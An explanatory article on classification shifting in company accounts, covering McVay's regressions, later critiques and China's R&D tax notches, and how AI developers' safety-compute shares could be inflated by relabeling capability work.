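# Classification shifting in company accounts and the relabeling of AI capability work as safety spending

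## What classification shifting is and what a safety spending figure measures

A company's income statement, which shows what it earned and spent over a year, has one line for the cost of making its goods, another for selling them and running the offices, and often a third for unusual charges such as closing a factory. Classification shifting means moving a cost or a revenue from one category to another so that a subtotal looks better while the total stays the same. *Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting* (McVay, 2006), which later accounting research cites for the term, defined it as "the deliberate misclassification of items within the income statement".

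Classification shifting is also possible outside income statements, in any report that sorts money, staff or computing time under headings. AI developers have begun to publish such reports on safety work, which is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. A developer could raise its safety figure by including some of its capability work, meaning the research, data, training and internal computing that make its systems more capable. There is no documented case of a developer doing this deliberately. The risk is an inference from what companies have done with other labels, mainly in their accounts and tax claims.

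### A worked example

Suppose a company has sales of 1,000, cost of goods sold of 600, and selling, general and administrative expenses of 250. Its core earnings, which are sales minus those two costs, before special items, are 150. Special items are costs or gains that the company reports as unusual or one-off. Here they are a cost of 50, so profit is 100, ignoring depreciation, interest and tax. The company now reports 20 of its ordinary administrative expenses as a special item.

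| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of goods sold | 600 | 600 |
| Selling and administrative expenses | 250 | 230 |
| Core earnings | 150 | 170 |
| Special items | 50 | 70 |
| Profit | 100 | 100 |

Core earnings have risen from 15 to 17 percent of sales, although the company's sales and total expenses are unchanged. If analysts had forecast core earnings of 165, the company would now beat the forecast instead of missing it. The extra 20 in special items would do little harm, because analysts usually leave those items out of their forecasts.

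A company may not need to invent much to move the 20 there. If it is restructuring, it can add ordinary severance pay to the restructuring charge. It can also attribute more of its legal costs to a merger than the merger caused. McVay also mentions late-1990s spending to keep old software working past the year 2000, which might have included the salaries of permanent computer staff. She cites a case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the food company Borden had put $192 million of marketing expenses into a restructuring charge. Companies can also move revenue in the opposite direction. IBM set one-off gains from selling assets against its selling and administrative expenses, which made its core earnings look higher.

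### How it differs from other ways of managing earnings

Accountants use the term "earnings management" to mean masking a company's true performance. Before McVay, researchers had mostly studied two other forms of it. One uses accruals, which record a cost or a revenue in a different period from the cash payment. Many accruals depend on estimates. The company in the example could take 20 off its estimate of the customer debts that will go unpaid. Core earnings would rise to 170 and profit to 120, but the company would have to record the loss in a later year, when the customers fail to pay.

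The other form changes what the company does. Managers might cut 20 from advertising or research, which again lifts this year's profit to 120 and breaks no accounting rule. As a result, the company later loses sales or never develops some products.

Classification shifting leaves profit at 100 and does not reduce profit in any later year, so there is no "settling up", in McVay's phrase. But the ordinary expense recurs the next year, and core earnings then fall back to their true level unless the company can move the expense into another special item. Unlike cutting the research budget, misclassification breaks accounting rules. It also works only on readers who look at subtotals, and McVay conceded that it would be pointless if everyone read only the profit line.

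An unchanged total draws less scrutiny because much of an auditor's work goes into finding costs that were left out or recorded in the wrong year, and a shifted cost has neither fault. An auditor who traces the 20 finds a genuine bill for the right amount in the right period. Only the heading is wrong, and the paperwork may be too general to show which heading is right. McVay added that auditors may spend less effort on a question that cannot change profit. Auditors do look for odd movements in margins, but companies with large special items tend to be doing badly, so even their inflated core earnings may be below last year's level and the industry's. McVay drew these reasons to expect light scrutiny from earlier research and the logic of auditing. Her own data came from company accounts, and she did not observe auditors at work.

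The definition is hard to apply because it depends on intent. A clerk's error, an honest judgment about a borderline cost and a deliberate shift can all produce the figures in the right-hand column of the table.

### Two directions

In most of the accounting research, a company moves a cost out of a category that readers watch. It has to put the cost in another category, but doesn't want to draw attention to that category. Special items work well because readers discount them. Vernando and Mustakini (2025), in *Earnings and cash flow management using classification shifting*, reviewed 92 articles and found that raising reported income is still the dominant motive in the literature.

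Relabeling is classification shifting into a category that brings the company praise or money, or helps it comply with the law. The company wants the new category to look large, and the cost may come from a category that nobody was watching. McVay named research and development as another account that managers probably use for shifting, because people associate it with future benefits. Where a government gives tax relief for research, the company also gains money from the label.

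Safety spending would attract shifting of this second kind. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of computing on research and counts 60 of them as safety work. If it relabels 20 units of capability research as safety work, it can report 80. The published safety share rises from 6 percent to 8 percent, but the total is still 1,000 units and the experiments are the same.

The direction of a shift affects how long it can last. Readers expect special items to be rare, so they may doubt a company that reports them every year. They expect safety work to recur, so a developer could relabel the same 20 units every year and appear steadily committed to safety. But the relabeled work sits under the heading that interested readers will examine, and someone who obtains a list of the safety projects might recognize work that does not belong there.

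### The computing terms

Much of an AI developer's spending goes on compute, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines as specialized chips and the data centers and electricity that run them. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numerical values until its outputs fit the data or the goals the developer has set. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as answers or code. Post-training is further training after a model's first long run over large amounts of data, and developers use it to shape both how the model behaves and what it can do.

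Writers define inference differently. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* divides a developer's compute into inference, capability research and safety research, and uses "inference" only for serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for public reporting of compute, separates external inference for customers from internal inference. Internal inference includes model tests, coding agents used by the developer's own staff, and the practice attempts from which a model learns during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Calling compute "inference" therefore does not show whether it went to the product, capability work or safety work.

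### The parts of a safety share

A safety share is the amount of resources a developer counts as safety work, divided by a stated total. A reader needs to know the numerator, denominator, unit and period to understand what the percentage measures. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a share of 6 percent in September 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that the numerator covered alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (understanding what happens inside them) and evaluation. The denominator was the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and the period was the week from 13 to 20 July.

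The numerator depends on what counts as safety work. Dean and Larsen give an invented disclosure in which research with minimal effect on capabilities takes 4 percent of all compute and safeguard classifiers, the programs that check for misuse, take another 4 percent. If all of that research is safety research, the developer's safety share is 4 percent when the classifiers are counted as a cost of serving customers and 8 percent when they are counted as safety work. Both readings are sensible. Dual-purpose work, which reduces risk and also improves the product or the model's abilities, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a theoretical study of how to divide compute, holds that enforcing such a division requires a meaningful distinction between inference, safety research and capability research. It also models cases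 in which safety work advances capability even though an observer has recorded the division correctly.

The choice of denominator can nearly double the figure. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a developer divides all its compute between customer inference, capability research and safety research, with shares $i$, $x$ and $s$ such that

$$i + x + s = 1.$$

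The baseline sets $x = 0.50$ and $s = 0.05$, which leaves 0.45 for customers. Safety has 5 percent of all compute. Measured against research compute alone, the same work has a share of

$$\frac{s}{s+x} = \frac{0.05}{0.55} \approx 9.1\%.$$

These are assumptions in a model, not measurements of any company, but the same arithmetic applies to real figures. A developer could also raise its safety share by reducing the research total. If it had 60 units of safety work in 1,000 units of research and reclassified 250 units of capability research as product operations, the total would fall to 750 and the safety share would rise from 6 to 8 percent, without any project being moved into the safety category.

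A safety spending figure may measure money, computing time or staff, and the three can give very different results for the same company. Suppose a developer spends 900 on compute and 100 on staff, and safety work accounts for 18 of the compute spending and 20 of the staff spending. The safety share is then 2 percent by compute, 20 percent by staff cost and 3.8 percent by total spending. Such a gap is plausible because some safety research needs people more than chips. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself pointed out this limitation of compute figures.

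Computing time also needs a common measure. An hour on a new chip does far more work than an hour on an old one, so Dean and Larsen propose converting all chips into equivalents of one chip, such as Nvidia's H100, and publishing the conversion ratios. Without that step, a developer that gave its safety staff 100 hours on old chips and its capability staff 900 hours on chips three times as powerful could report a safety share of 10 percent. After conversion, the share is 100 out of 2,800 old-chip hours, or 3.6 percent.

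The reporting period matters because developers use compute unevenly. A week of heavy testing before a release will show a higher safety share than a week in the middle of a large training run. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks, each covering the whole interval, which makes it harder to choose a flattering week. Over longer periods, growth in total compute complicates comparisons. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that installed compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a safety team that keeps the same number of GPU-hours would see its share halve in six months, and would need twice the hours to keep its share constant. If a developer publishes only the percentage, readers cannot tell whether a drop reflects a cut in safety work or growth in everything else.

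### The missing standard

No accounting standard defines AI safety spending. Epoch AI's *company spending breakdown*, an outside estimate of three AI companies' costs, divides them into research compute, other compute, staffing and a remainder, with no category for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out that the voluntary accord six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not set any amount of compute for safety research. Capability work also lacks a settled definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, wrote that any limit on the compute used to improve AI capabilities would need a standardized definition of capability activities, and offered a draft of one.

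In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner examines reported information and gives a conclusion on it. The practitioner needs criteria for judging that information, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) makes suitable criteria a precondition for assurance work on sustainability reports. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. It considers criteria reliable if similarly qualified practitioners would measure the same thing in reasonably consistent ways. Safety shares do not yet meet that condition, since one careful accountant could arrive at 4 percent for the invented disclosure with its safeguard classifiers and another at 8 percent.

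## Statistical studies of company accounts

Published accounts show the total under each heading but not the individual expenses that make it up, so researchers cannot see a misplaced cost directly. They use an expectation model, a regression that predicts a figure from other facts about the company, and test the difference between the reported and predicted figures for signs of manipulation. Accounting researchers had long studied accruals this way before McVay applied the method to core earnings. She reasoned that if managers move ordinary expenses into special items, companies with larger special items should report higher core earnings than the model predicts.

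### The expected figure

McVay took data for 1988 to 2003 from Compustat, a database of company accounts. She dropped companies with sales below $1 million, companies that had changed the end of their financial year, and industries with fewer than 15 companies in a given year. That left 76,901 firm-years, each covering one company's accounts for one year.

She divided core earnings by sales, which allows a comparison between large and small companies:

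$$CE_t = \frac{\text{sales}_t - \text{cost of goods sold}_t - \text{selling, general and administrative expenses}_t}{\text{sales}_t}$$

McVay left depreciation out of the expenses used to calculate core earnings. A company that writes down a factory has less to depreciate afterwards, so if depreciation were counted, its core earnings would rise even without any shifting.

A direct comparison of companies with and without special items would be useless, because companies tend to book restructuring charges and write-downs when business is bad. Those with special items of at least 5 percent of sales had average core earnings of −0.140, against 0.095 for the rest. Any inflation from shifting is small beside that gap. The model therefore has to account for performance first:

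$$CE_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 CE_{t-1} + \beta_2 ATO_t + \beta_3 ACC_{t-1} + \beta_4 ACC_t + \beta_5 \Delta S_t + \beta_6 N_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Last year's core earnings, $CE_{t-1}$, are the strongest predictor. $ATO_t$ is asset turnover (sales divided by average net operating assets), and companies with high turnover tend to have thinner margins. $ACC_{t-1}$ and $ACC_t$ are last year's and this year's accruals as a fraction of sales, which McVay measured as profit minus cash from operations. She included last year's accruals because earnings from accruals persist less than earnings received in cash. She included this year's because accruals fall sharply when a company does very badly. $\Delta S_t$ is sales growth, which reduces fixed costs as a share of sales. $N_t$ equals sales growth when sales fell and zero otherwise, because costs rise more when sales grow than they fall when sales shrink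 by the same amount.

McVay estimated the equation separately for each industry and year, in 599 regressions, so that a bad year for a whole industry would not look like manipulation by its members. For each company she used coefficients estimated without that company's own figures. The median regression explained 78 percent of the variation in core earnings.

To see the model at work, take her median coefficients and a company with core earnings of 0.12 last year, asset turnover of 2, accruals of −0.05 in both years and sales growth of 10 percent. Its expected core earnings are

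$$0.03 + 0.74(0.12) - 0.002(2) - 0.18(-0.05) + 0.18(-0.05) + 0.05(0.10) \approx 0.12.$$

If the company reports 0.13, its unexpected core earnings are 0.01, or 1 percent of sales.

### Special items and the unexplained remainder

The main test is a second regression, of unexpected core earnings on special items:

$$UCE_t = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 SI_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $SI_t$ is special items as a fraction of sales, counting only items that reduce profit. If no company shifts expenses, $\alpha_1$ should be zero. McVay's estimate was 0.022, with a t-statistic of 4.61 (researchers usually take a value above about 2 as unlikely to be chance). She interpreted this to mean that 2.2 cents of every dollar of special items were really ordinary operating expenses.

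The amounts shifted are modest. The average across all firm-years, including the 69 percent without any such special items, is $287,000, or about half a cent per share. Among the 8,043 firm-years with special items of at least 5 percent of sales, the average is $1.66 million, or almost three cents per share, which is still enough to turn a missed forecast into a met one. Very large companies raise that average. The median special item in this group was $11.3 million, and 2.2 percent of that is about $250,000.

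An honest restructuring could produce the same association. A company that closes its worst factories books a large special item, and its remaining business may immediately become more profitable. McVay separated the two explanations by looking at the following year, when a real improvement should last but a shifted expense should recur and lower core earnings again. She built a second model to predict the change in core earnings, then regressed the following year's unexpected change on the current year's special items. The coefficient was −0.010. For each dollar of special items, core earnings were 2.2 cents higher than expected in the first year and lost 1 cent of that in the second.

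So less than half of the excess reversed. McVay suspected that some companies were shifting again, and about 16 percent of her sample had special items two years running. She mentions Eastman Kodak, which reported "nonrecurring" losses in ten years out of twelve. The coefficient was −0.026, a full reversal, for companies without another special item the next year, and indistinguishable from zero for those with one. Repeated shifting would explain this, but so would a restructuring that lasts several years and keeps producing real savings.

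McVay also ran a smaller test, for which she read companies' annual reports and earnings announcements herself. It covered 190 firm-years between 1996 and 2000 in which a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had special items of at least 5 percent of sales. She sorted the charges by kind. Salaries and legal bills are hard to misclassify as a write-off of goodwill or equipment, or as a loss on selling an asset. She treated the other charges, such as restructuring and merger costs, as open to shifting. For these "shiftable" charges the coefficient was 0.268, and part of the excess reversed the next year. For the write-offs and sale losses it was 0.024, which is not statistically different from zero. This difference makes it harder to attribute the main result to the general condition of struggling companies.

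### The test around analyst forecasts

Managers gain most from shifting when it lets them meet stock analysts' earnings forecasts. McVay therefore compared companies whose earnings equaled the forecast or beat it by one cent a share with other companies that had forecasts. The estimated shift was 4.2 percent of special items in the first group and 1.5 percent in the second. Investors punish fast-growing companies especially hard for missing a forecast, and among companies with the highest market value relative to book value, the estimate for those that just met the forecast rose to 16.2 percent.

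As a check, she replaced "just met" with "met or beat by any amount", and the difference disappeared. That counts against the idea that companies which meet forecasts are simply doing better than the model predicts. But the "just met" band, zero to one cent, held 20,606 of the 42,464 firm-years with a forecast, nearly half, and many of those companies would presumably have met their forecasts without reclassifying anything.

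### The problem with accruals

McVay's main result depends on how the model treats accruals. When she removed this year's and last year's accruals, or measured them without special items, the coefficient on special items turned negative. She reported these alternatives alongside her main estimate.

| Accruals in the expectation model | Effect of special items on unexpected core earnings, same year | Effect on unexpected change, next year |
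|---|---|---|
| None | −0.174 | 0.060 |
| Core earnings minus operating cash flow | −0.069 | 0.052 |
| Profit minus operating cash flow, with estimated special-item accruals taken out | −0.032 | 0.010 |
| Profit minus operating cash flow (main model) | 0.022 | −0.010 |

Shifting predicts a positive number in the middle column and a negative one on the right. Only the bottom row fits.

A write-down is a special item that lowers profit but takes no cash out of the company, so it lowers accruals by the same amount (ignoring tax). Suppose the company with expected core earnings of 0.12 writes down a factory by 10 percent of sales. Its accruals drop from −0.05 to −0.15. With a coefficient of 0.18 on this year's accruals, its expected core earnings drop by 0.018, to about 0.10. If the company then reports 0.12, as it would have done without the write-down, the model shows unexpected core earnings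 of 0.018 even though the company shifted no expenses. Dividing that by the special item gives a coefficient of 0.18, eight times the one McVay attributed to shifting.

This creates a false result if write-downs carry less information about this year's trading than ordinary accruals do, because the model has to treat both alike. If a write-down is as good a sign of a bad year as any other fall in accruals, the model's lower prediction is correct. Leaving accruals out has the opposite defect. The model then predicts results that are too good for companies in a slump, and their poor actual results hide any sign of shifting. McVay took this to be the reason for the negative coefficients, and conceded that "the reliance on an imperfect model" limited her study.

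McVay offered some support for that view. Among companies whose core earnings were not negative, where the slump should matter less, the model without accruals gave a positive net coefficient of 0.041. The 190 hand-sorted firm-years provide further evidence. Leaving out accruals lowered the coefficient for shiftable charges to 0.092, which was only weakly significant, and the coefficient for write-offs and sale losses to −0.293. The second coefficient fell more, as the arithmetic link would lead one to expect, but the gap between the two kinds of charge is wide in either model. The size of McVay's estimate is therefore much less secure than her finding that charges behave differently when ordinary expenses can be shifted into them.

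### Quarterly accounts

In *Classification Shifting and Special Items*, Barua and Cready ask whether the evidence reflects earnings management or a consequence of research design. With two co-authors, they also developed the best-known fix for the possible design problem, an expectation model that does not depend on the accruals special items create, and applied it to quarterly accounts in *Managing Earnings Using Classification Shifting* (Fan, Barua and colleagues, 2010).

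Fan and colleagues still found shifting, and found it more likely in the fourth quarter than in the first three. This timing makes sense because by then managers know how far the year's figures are from a target and have little time left to change the business itself. Auditors examine the annual accounts but not the interim ones, so managers also have less freedom over accruals at the end of the year. The researchers also found more shifting where managers seemed to have used up their room to manipulate accruals, and where shifting helped a company reach one of several earnings benchmarks.

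This answers the objection about accruals better than McVay's own checks did, because the result no longer depends on the suspect variable. The seasonal pattern is also harder to attribute to a slump, which would usually affect every quarter. Some innocent explanations remain possible. For example, a manager who is about to miss an annual target might postpone an advertising campaign until January.

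### Real cuts and honest classification

Postponed spending is the main alternative explanation to classification shifting. Like a shift, it lifts core earnings for a year, after which the expense returns. Unlike a shift, it also raises total profit, but outsiders can't use this to tell the two apart because they don't know what profit would otherwise have been. Struggling companies both cut spending and book special items, so their spending cuts could look like misclassification in a regression.

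To check whether emergency cuts could explain her results, McVay repeated the test within five groups of companies ranked by performance. She found signs of shifting in every group, whereas emergency cuts should have produced them only among the worst performers. Her results also held when she controlled for changes in research and development spending, but managers can cut other budgets too, and many companies spend little or nothing on research.

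Nagar and Sen (2016), in *Classification Shifting*, controlled for a wider set of real actions by managers, covering discretionary spending in general and inventory. Inventory matters because a factory that produces more than it sells spreads its fixed costs over more units, which lowers the reported cost of each unit sold. In data from 1990 to 2010, their model explained and forecast core earnings better than McVay's, and they still found shifting in the full sample. They concluded that her model seems to overstate the amount of shifting, because it does not control for performance well enough and the sample probably contains many companies in poor condition.

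McVay had argued instead that her figure was a lower bound. A company that shifts the same expense every year has already inflated the past core earnings the model uses for its prediction, so the model detects mainly temporary shifting. Both points can be right, and because the errors run in opposite directions, the true average could be above or below 2.2 percent. Later work supports the existence of shifting more strongly than it supports any one estimate of its size. Nagar and Sen also found that shifting continued after 2001 and had grown.

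Another objection is that the pattern is real but is not misconduct. *A Theory of Classification* presents a simple game in which companies choose how to classify and report their results. The game produces the patterns that researchers commonly observe, even though no company misreports. In the model, companies use the headings to signal which parts of their earnings will persist. The paper argues that signaling also explains some findings that misreporting cannot, and advises against basing policy on the presumption that classification shifting is earnings management.

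A formal model of this kind shows only that honest reporting could produce the data. Some companies certainly did misreport, as Borden did with its marketing expenses. But the model does weaken the inference that most of these studies make from a statistical pattern to a manager's intent, because a researcher with only the published totals has no independent evidence of what the manager knew about a cost when classifying it.

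### Which companies shift

If shifting is one of several ways to improve the figures, managers should use it more when the others are harder or unavailable. Abernathy, Beyer and Rapley tested this in *Earnings Management Constraints* (2014), using 33,619 firm-years from 1988 to 2011. They counted a company as a shifter in a given year if its core earnings were higher than the model predicted and its earnings per share as analysts measure them, usually without special items, exceeded its official earnings per share. This rule marked 21 percent of firm-years, but it must have included some honest companies that had a good year and a genuine one-off charge, so the 21 percent is not an estimate of how many companies cheat.

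They also found that weak finances made the label more likely. A company near failure can hardly afford to cut the spending that keeps it operating, but it can relabel costs for free. A small share of the industry's sales had the same effect, presumably because a bad business decision does more harm to a company under pressure from competitors. Nagar and Sen also studied distress, using Indian companies from 1996 to 2011, and found that managers used classification shifting mainly to avoid reporting an operating loss.

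Less intuitively, companies with more of their shares held by institutions, such as pension and investment funds, were more likely to appear as shifters. Abernathy and colleagues had thought that these investors might either discourage shifting or encourage it. As sophisticated readers, they might spot a misplaced cost, but they also watch for cuts to research and other long-term spending, which makes it harder for companies to use such cuts as an alternative to shifting. The second effect seems to have been stronger.

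Companies facing certain limits on accrual manipulation were also more likely to be labeled shifters. Past accrual manipulation tends to leave a company with large net operating assets relative to its sales, and with less room to do more. The odds of being labeled a shifter were about 21 percent higher for companies with net operating assets above their industry's median. They were about 19 percent higher where analysts published a cash flow forecast, which makes it easier to see how much of the earnings is accruals. Each of these would raise the probability for an average company from 21 percent to about 24 percent. Having a large auditor made no detectable difference, nor did reporting after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that tightened financial reporting.

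Abernathy and colleagues also found that companies with unexpectedly large real cuts or accruals were less likely to shift. They attribute this to the order in which managers can act. Managers have to cut spending during the year, before they know the final result, but can adjust accruals after the year ends and before the books close. They can choose headings until they announce the earnings, so shifting is the last resort for closing a remaining gap. Shifting also breaks the accounting rules most clearly, which is a reason to try the other methods first.

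The expectation model in this study used only working capital accruals, which are changes in items such as inventory, customer debts and unpaid bills. A factory write-down does not affect those items, so the arithmetic link that affected McVay's model is weaker. The link remains for restructuring costs that the company has recorded but not yet paid.

### Revenue shifting and the choice of line

Some researchers have tested whether companies shift revenue instead of expenses. Readers who mistake a one-off gain for operating revenue may expect the company to earn the same amount again. Rehman, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Earnings management using classification shifting of revenues*, studied 2,920 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2003 to 2019. They concluded that managers reported non-operating revenue as operating revenue, and that companies with losses or low growth did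 so more persistently. This fits the American finding that shifting is associated with financial weakness.

Bansal (2024), in *Expense shifting and revenue shifting in the income statement*, finds that revenue shifting and expense shifting appear to be substitutes. The paper also examines a form of misclassification that changes both core earnings and gross profit, which is sales minus cost of goods sold and another subtotal that readers watch. McVay's measure combines cost of goods sold with selling and administrative expenses, so it cannot show which of them a company has reduced. Fan and Liu (2017), in *Misclassifying Core Expenses as Special Items*, point out that both her study and the quarterly one leave this question open. A researcher who tests for only one form of shifting may therefore miss shifting by a company that uses another.

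Companies' room to shift items depends partly on the rules for each heading. Rehman and colleagues found less revenue shifting in China after the country adopted international financial reporting standards, the accounting rules used in most large economies outside the United States. Zalata and Roberts (2017), in *Managing earnings using classification shifting*, studied expenses in the United Kingdom, where the same standards regulated the disclosure of non-recurring items less closely than the national rules they replaced. Earlier work had found only weak evidence of misclassification under the old rules, and Zalata and Roberts found more evidence after the change. The two findings are compatible because a general improvement in accounting standards can still loosen the rules for one heading.

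### Whether investors notice

Shifting benefits a company only if readers take the subtotal at face value, at least for a while. McVay tested this with share returns over the year that began four months after the accounts closed. Among companies that analysts followed, those with both high unexpected core earnings and high special items underperformed others by 9.6 percent, after she controlled for other known influences on returns. This estimate was only weakly significant. For 1996 to 2002, the gap was 19.1 percent and somewhat more statistically significant. When she included companies without analyst coverage, the gap was no longer significant. Investors seem to have been disappointed when the shifted expenses recurred, but the evidence is weak.

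Other researchers have found that investors are sometimes misled by shifting and sometimes suspicious of it. Abernathy and colleagues cite one study in which the market overpriced the core earnings of companies that shift, and another in which investors rewarded British companies that met forecasts through shifting less than those that met them genuinely.

In a more recent study, *Do Investors Price Classification Shifting?*, Bansal and Ali (2025) examined 3,085 companies listed on the Bombay Stock Exchange between 2000 and 2024. They grouped shares into portfolios and ran regressions across companies to test whether shifting predicted returns. Companies that shifted revenue had abnormal returns, which Bansal and Ali interpret as a premium investors demand for risk. Investors who distrust the accounts pay less for the share, so they earn a higher return later if nothing goes wrong. The results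 for expense shifting were inconsistent. The effects were weaker in companies with stronger boards.

Bansal and Ali describe the effect as both a premium and mispricing, but a premium implies that investors saw the problem, while mispricing implies that they missed it. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from returns alone. The different results for revenue and expenses suggest that investors find misplaced expenses harder to detect than misplaced revenue, or pay less attention to them.

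These gaps recur across the literature. In their 2025 review of 92 articles, Vernando and Mustakini found many on what leads companies to shift and few on what happens afterwards. They called for more work on endogeneity, where a supposed cause may itself depend on the outcome or on something nobody measured. Poor performance, for instance, can lead to special items, spending cuts and shifting at the same time. They also thought that the methods for detecting revenue shifting still needed validation, and that researchers had yet to rule out other mechanisms behind abnormal core earnings, nearly two decades after McVay's paper.

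### From an average to a single company

Special items explain 0.03 percent of the variation in McVay's unexpected core earnings. For a company with special items of 5 percent of sales, her coefficient implies a shift of about 0.1 percent of sales. But in half of all firm-years, core earnings were either more than 3.3 percent of sales below the prediction or more than 4.4 percent above it, for all sorts of ordinary reasons. The regression can detect a small average tendency because the errors largely cancel out over tens of thousands of firm-years. It cannot show that a particular company shifted expenses, and a company with large positive unexpected core earnings is most likely just having a good year.

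The average also does not show how unevenly companies shift expenses. Borden's $192 million was more than a hundred times the mean for companies with large special items, and many others presumably moved nothing. Such cases come to light through documents. McVay lists the distributor Anicom, whose one-time charge in 1999 included a bank fee for breaking the terms of a loan and the cost of improving its inventory system. She also mentions Nektar Therapeutics, which announced in 2005 that it would restate $27.6 million it had reported as research and development instead of selling, general and administrative expenses. Whether or not anyone intended it, that error moved expenses in the same direction as relabeling would. Most of the regressions would not detect it because they test for movement into special items.

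Nobody can run these regressions on frontier AI developers. McVay required at least 15 companies in each industry and year, and even a generous count of frontier developers would barely reach that number. The developers also don't publish comparable figures over time for safety and capability spending, which a researcher would need to predict what a safety share should be. Anthropic's 6 percent covers one week of its research compute. To detect an effect as small as the one McVay measured at ordinary levels of statistical significance, a researcher would need roughly 14,000 observations. Six developers reporting every two weeks would take about 90 years to produce them, although a larger shift would be detectable sooner.

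Even with longer series, the reversal test would be of little use, because a developer could relabel the same work every year. This year's expected share would then be based on last year's inflated share.

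## Rules that reward a cost label: research tax breaks and health insurance

Governments often reward companies for spending in a particular category. A company may pay less tax if it spends enough on research, and a health insurer may avoid paying refunds if it spends enough on care. In both cases the company gains by reporting more spending in the category, as an AI developer would with safety spending. These cases are therefore closer to the relabeling of capability work as safety spending than most studies of special items are.

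These cases also provide better evidence than published accounts. The rules reward spending that reaches known levels, so researchers know where to look for relabeling, and tax returns list costs in more detail than income statements do. The main difference from AI safety spending is that a developer gains reputation more than cash from a safety figure, but one of the cases, a new line in Chinese income statements, involves a similar reward.

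### China's tax notches

China's InnoCom program lets companies that qualify as high-tech enterprises pay corporate income tax of 15 percent on all their profit, instead of the standard 25 percent. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied the program in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, using the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. The main condition for qualifying is a minimum ratio of research spending to sales. Rules set in 2008 and in force throughout the study period required 6 percent for companies with sales below 50 million yuan, 4 percent for those between 50 and 200 million, and 3 percent for those above 200 million.

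Each of these levels was a notch, a threshold at which a reward jumps. Take a large company with sales of 1,000, profit of 100 and research spending of 29. Its research intensity is 2.9 percent, so it pays 25 in tax. If it relabels one unit of other costs as research, it reaches 3 percent and its tax falls to 15, while its profit before tax does not change.

Research intensity was one of several conditions in those years. At least 60 percent of sales had to come from high-tech products, at least 30 percent of the workforce had to have a college degree, and at least 10 percent had to work in research. The company also had to apply and go through a special audit. Some companies stayed just below a notch because they failed another condition or found the application too costly.

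The tax returns for 2011 show bunching, an excess of companies at or just above a threshold, at exactly 3, 4 and 6 percent. Small companies bunch only at 6 percent, medium ones only at 4 and large ones only at 3. Before 2008, when the program required 5 percent of every company, companies bunched only at 5 percent. Large foreign-owned companies did not bunch in those years, since most already had low tax rates. They began to bunch at 3 percent after the 2008 reform abolished their special rates. Little besides the tax cut would plausibly produce this pattern.

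### How a bunching estimate works

A spike in a chart shows that companies respond to a notch, but not how much extra research they report. To measure that, a researcher must estimate how companies would have been distributed without the notch. The bunching method counts the companies in each narrow band of research intensity. It fits a smooth curve to the counts far from the threshold, where the tax cut should not affect anyone's choice, and extends the curve across the region near the threshold. The difference between the curve and the actual counts measures the response.

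Suppose the notch is at 3 percent and only companies between 2 and 4 percent respond to it. These numbers are invented:

| Research intensity | Companies predicted by the curve | Companies observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0–2.5% | 100 | 70 |
| 2.5–3.0% | 90 | 40 |
| 3.0–3.5% | 80 | 150 |
| 3.5–4.0% | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 340 | 340 |

The data have 80 fewer companies below the notch than the curve does, and 80 more above it. If every company sits at the middle of its band, average research intensity is 2.93 percent on the curve and 3.10 percent in the data, so the notch has raised reported research in this region by about 6 percent. The curve has 190 companies below the notch and the data have 110, so 58 percent of the companies that could have moved did not.

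Chen and colleagues estimated the width of the affected region from the data by requiring the number of companies missing below the notch to match the excess above it. For 2011 they estimated that reported research in the region had risen by about 25 percent among large companies, 17 percent among medium ones and 10 percent among small ones. About half of the large companies that could have moved up to the notch stayed below it, as did 80 percent of the small ones.

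The weak point of the method is the curve, since nobody can observe what companies would have reported without the tax cut. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they fitted the curve in different ways, and when they took its shape from the large foreign-owned companies before 2008, which had no reason to bunch.

### The fall in other administrative expenses

Bunching alone cannot separate real research from relabeling, because a new laboratory and a relabeled travel bill both move a company up to the notch. To tell them apart, the researchers used the fact that Chinese companies at the time reported research as part of administrative expenses, together with office salaries, business travel and office equipment. Inventing a cost was difficult because China's value-added tax gives the authorities invoices from both parties to a transaction, but moving a real cost from one part of administrative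 expenses to another was much easier. According to a summary of the study on VoxEU, a site where economists describe their research, interviews with the financial controllers of large Chinese companies confirmed that this was the most likely method.

If companies relabel in this way, their other administrative expenses should drop at the notch, and they do. The drop is 0.8 percent of sales for large companies, about a quarter of the 3 percent they needed. It is 1.3 percent for medium companies and 1.4 percent for small ones. The researchers find no such drop farther from the notch, or when they test companies at a threshold that applies to a different size group.

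They also checked whether companies misreported their sales. A company could understate sales to raise its research intensity, or overstate them to enter a larger size class with a lower threshold. Sales did not jump at the notches, and companies did not cluster just above the size limits. One reason may be that superiors judge managers by sales, so a false figure would create other problems for the managers.

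This is stronger evidence than a regression of core earnings on special items. A slump can produce both low earnings and large special items, but it would not lower administrative expenses right at the 3 percent notch for large companies and the 6 percent notch for small ones. The drops do not show that every missing expense was misreported, however. A company preparing for a special audit might check its books more carefully and find research it had never counted. It might also cut office costs to pay for research. And companies choose whether to move up to the notch, so those just above it may differ from those just below in other ways. For that reason, Chen and colleagues did not treat the raw drops as the effect of the program.

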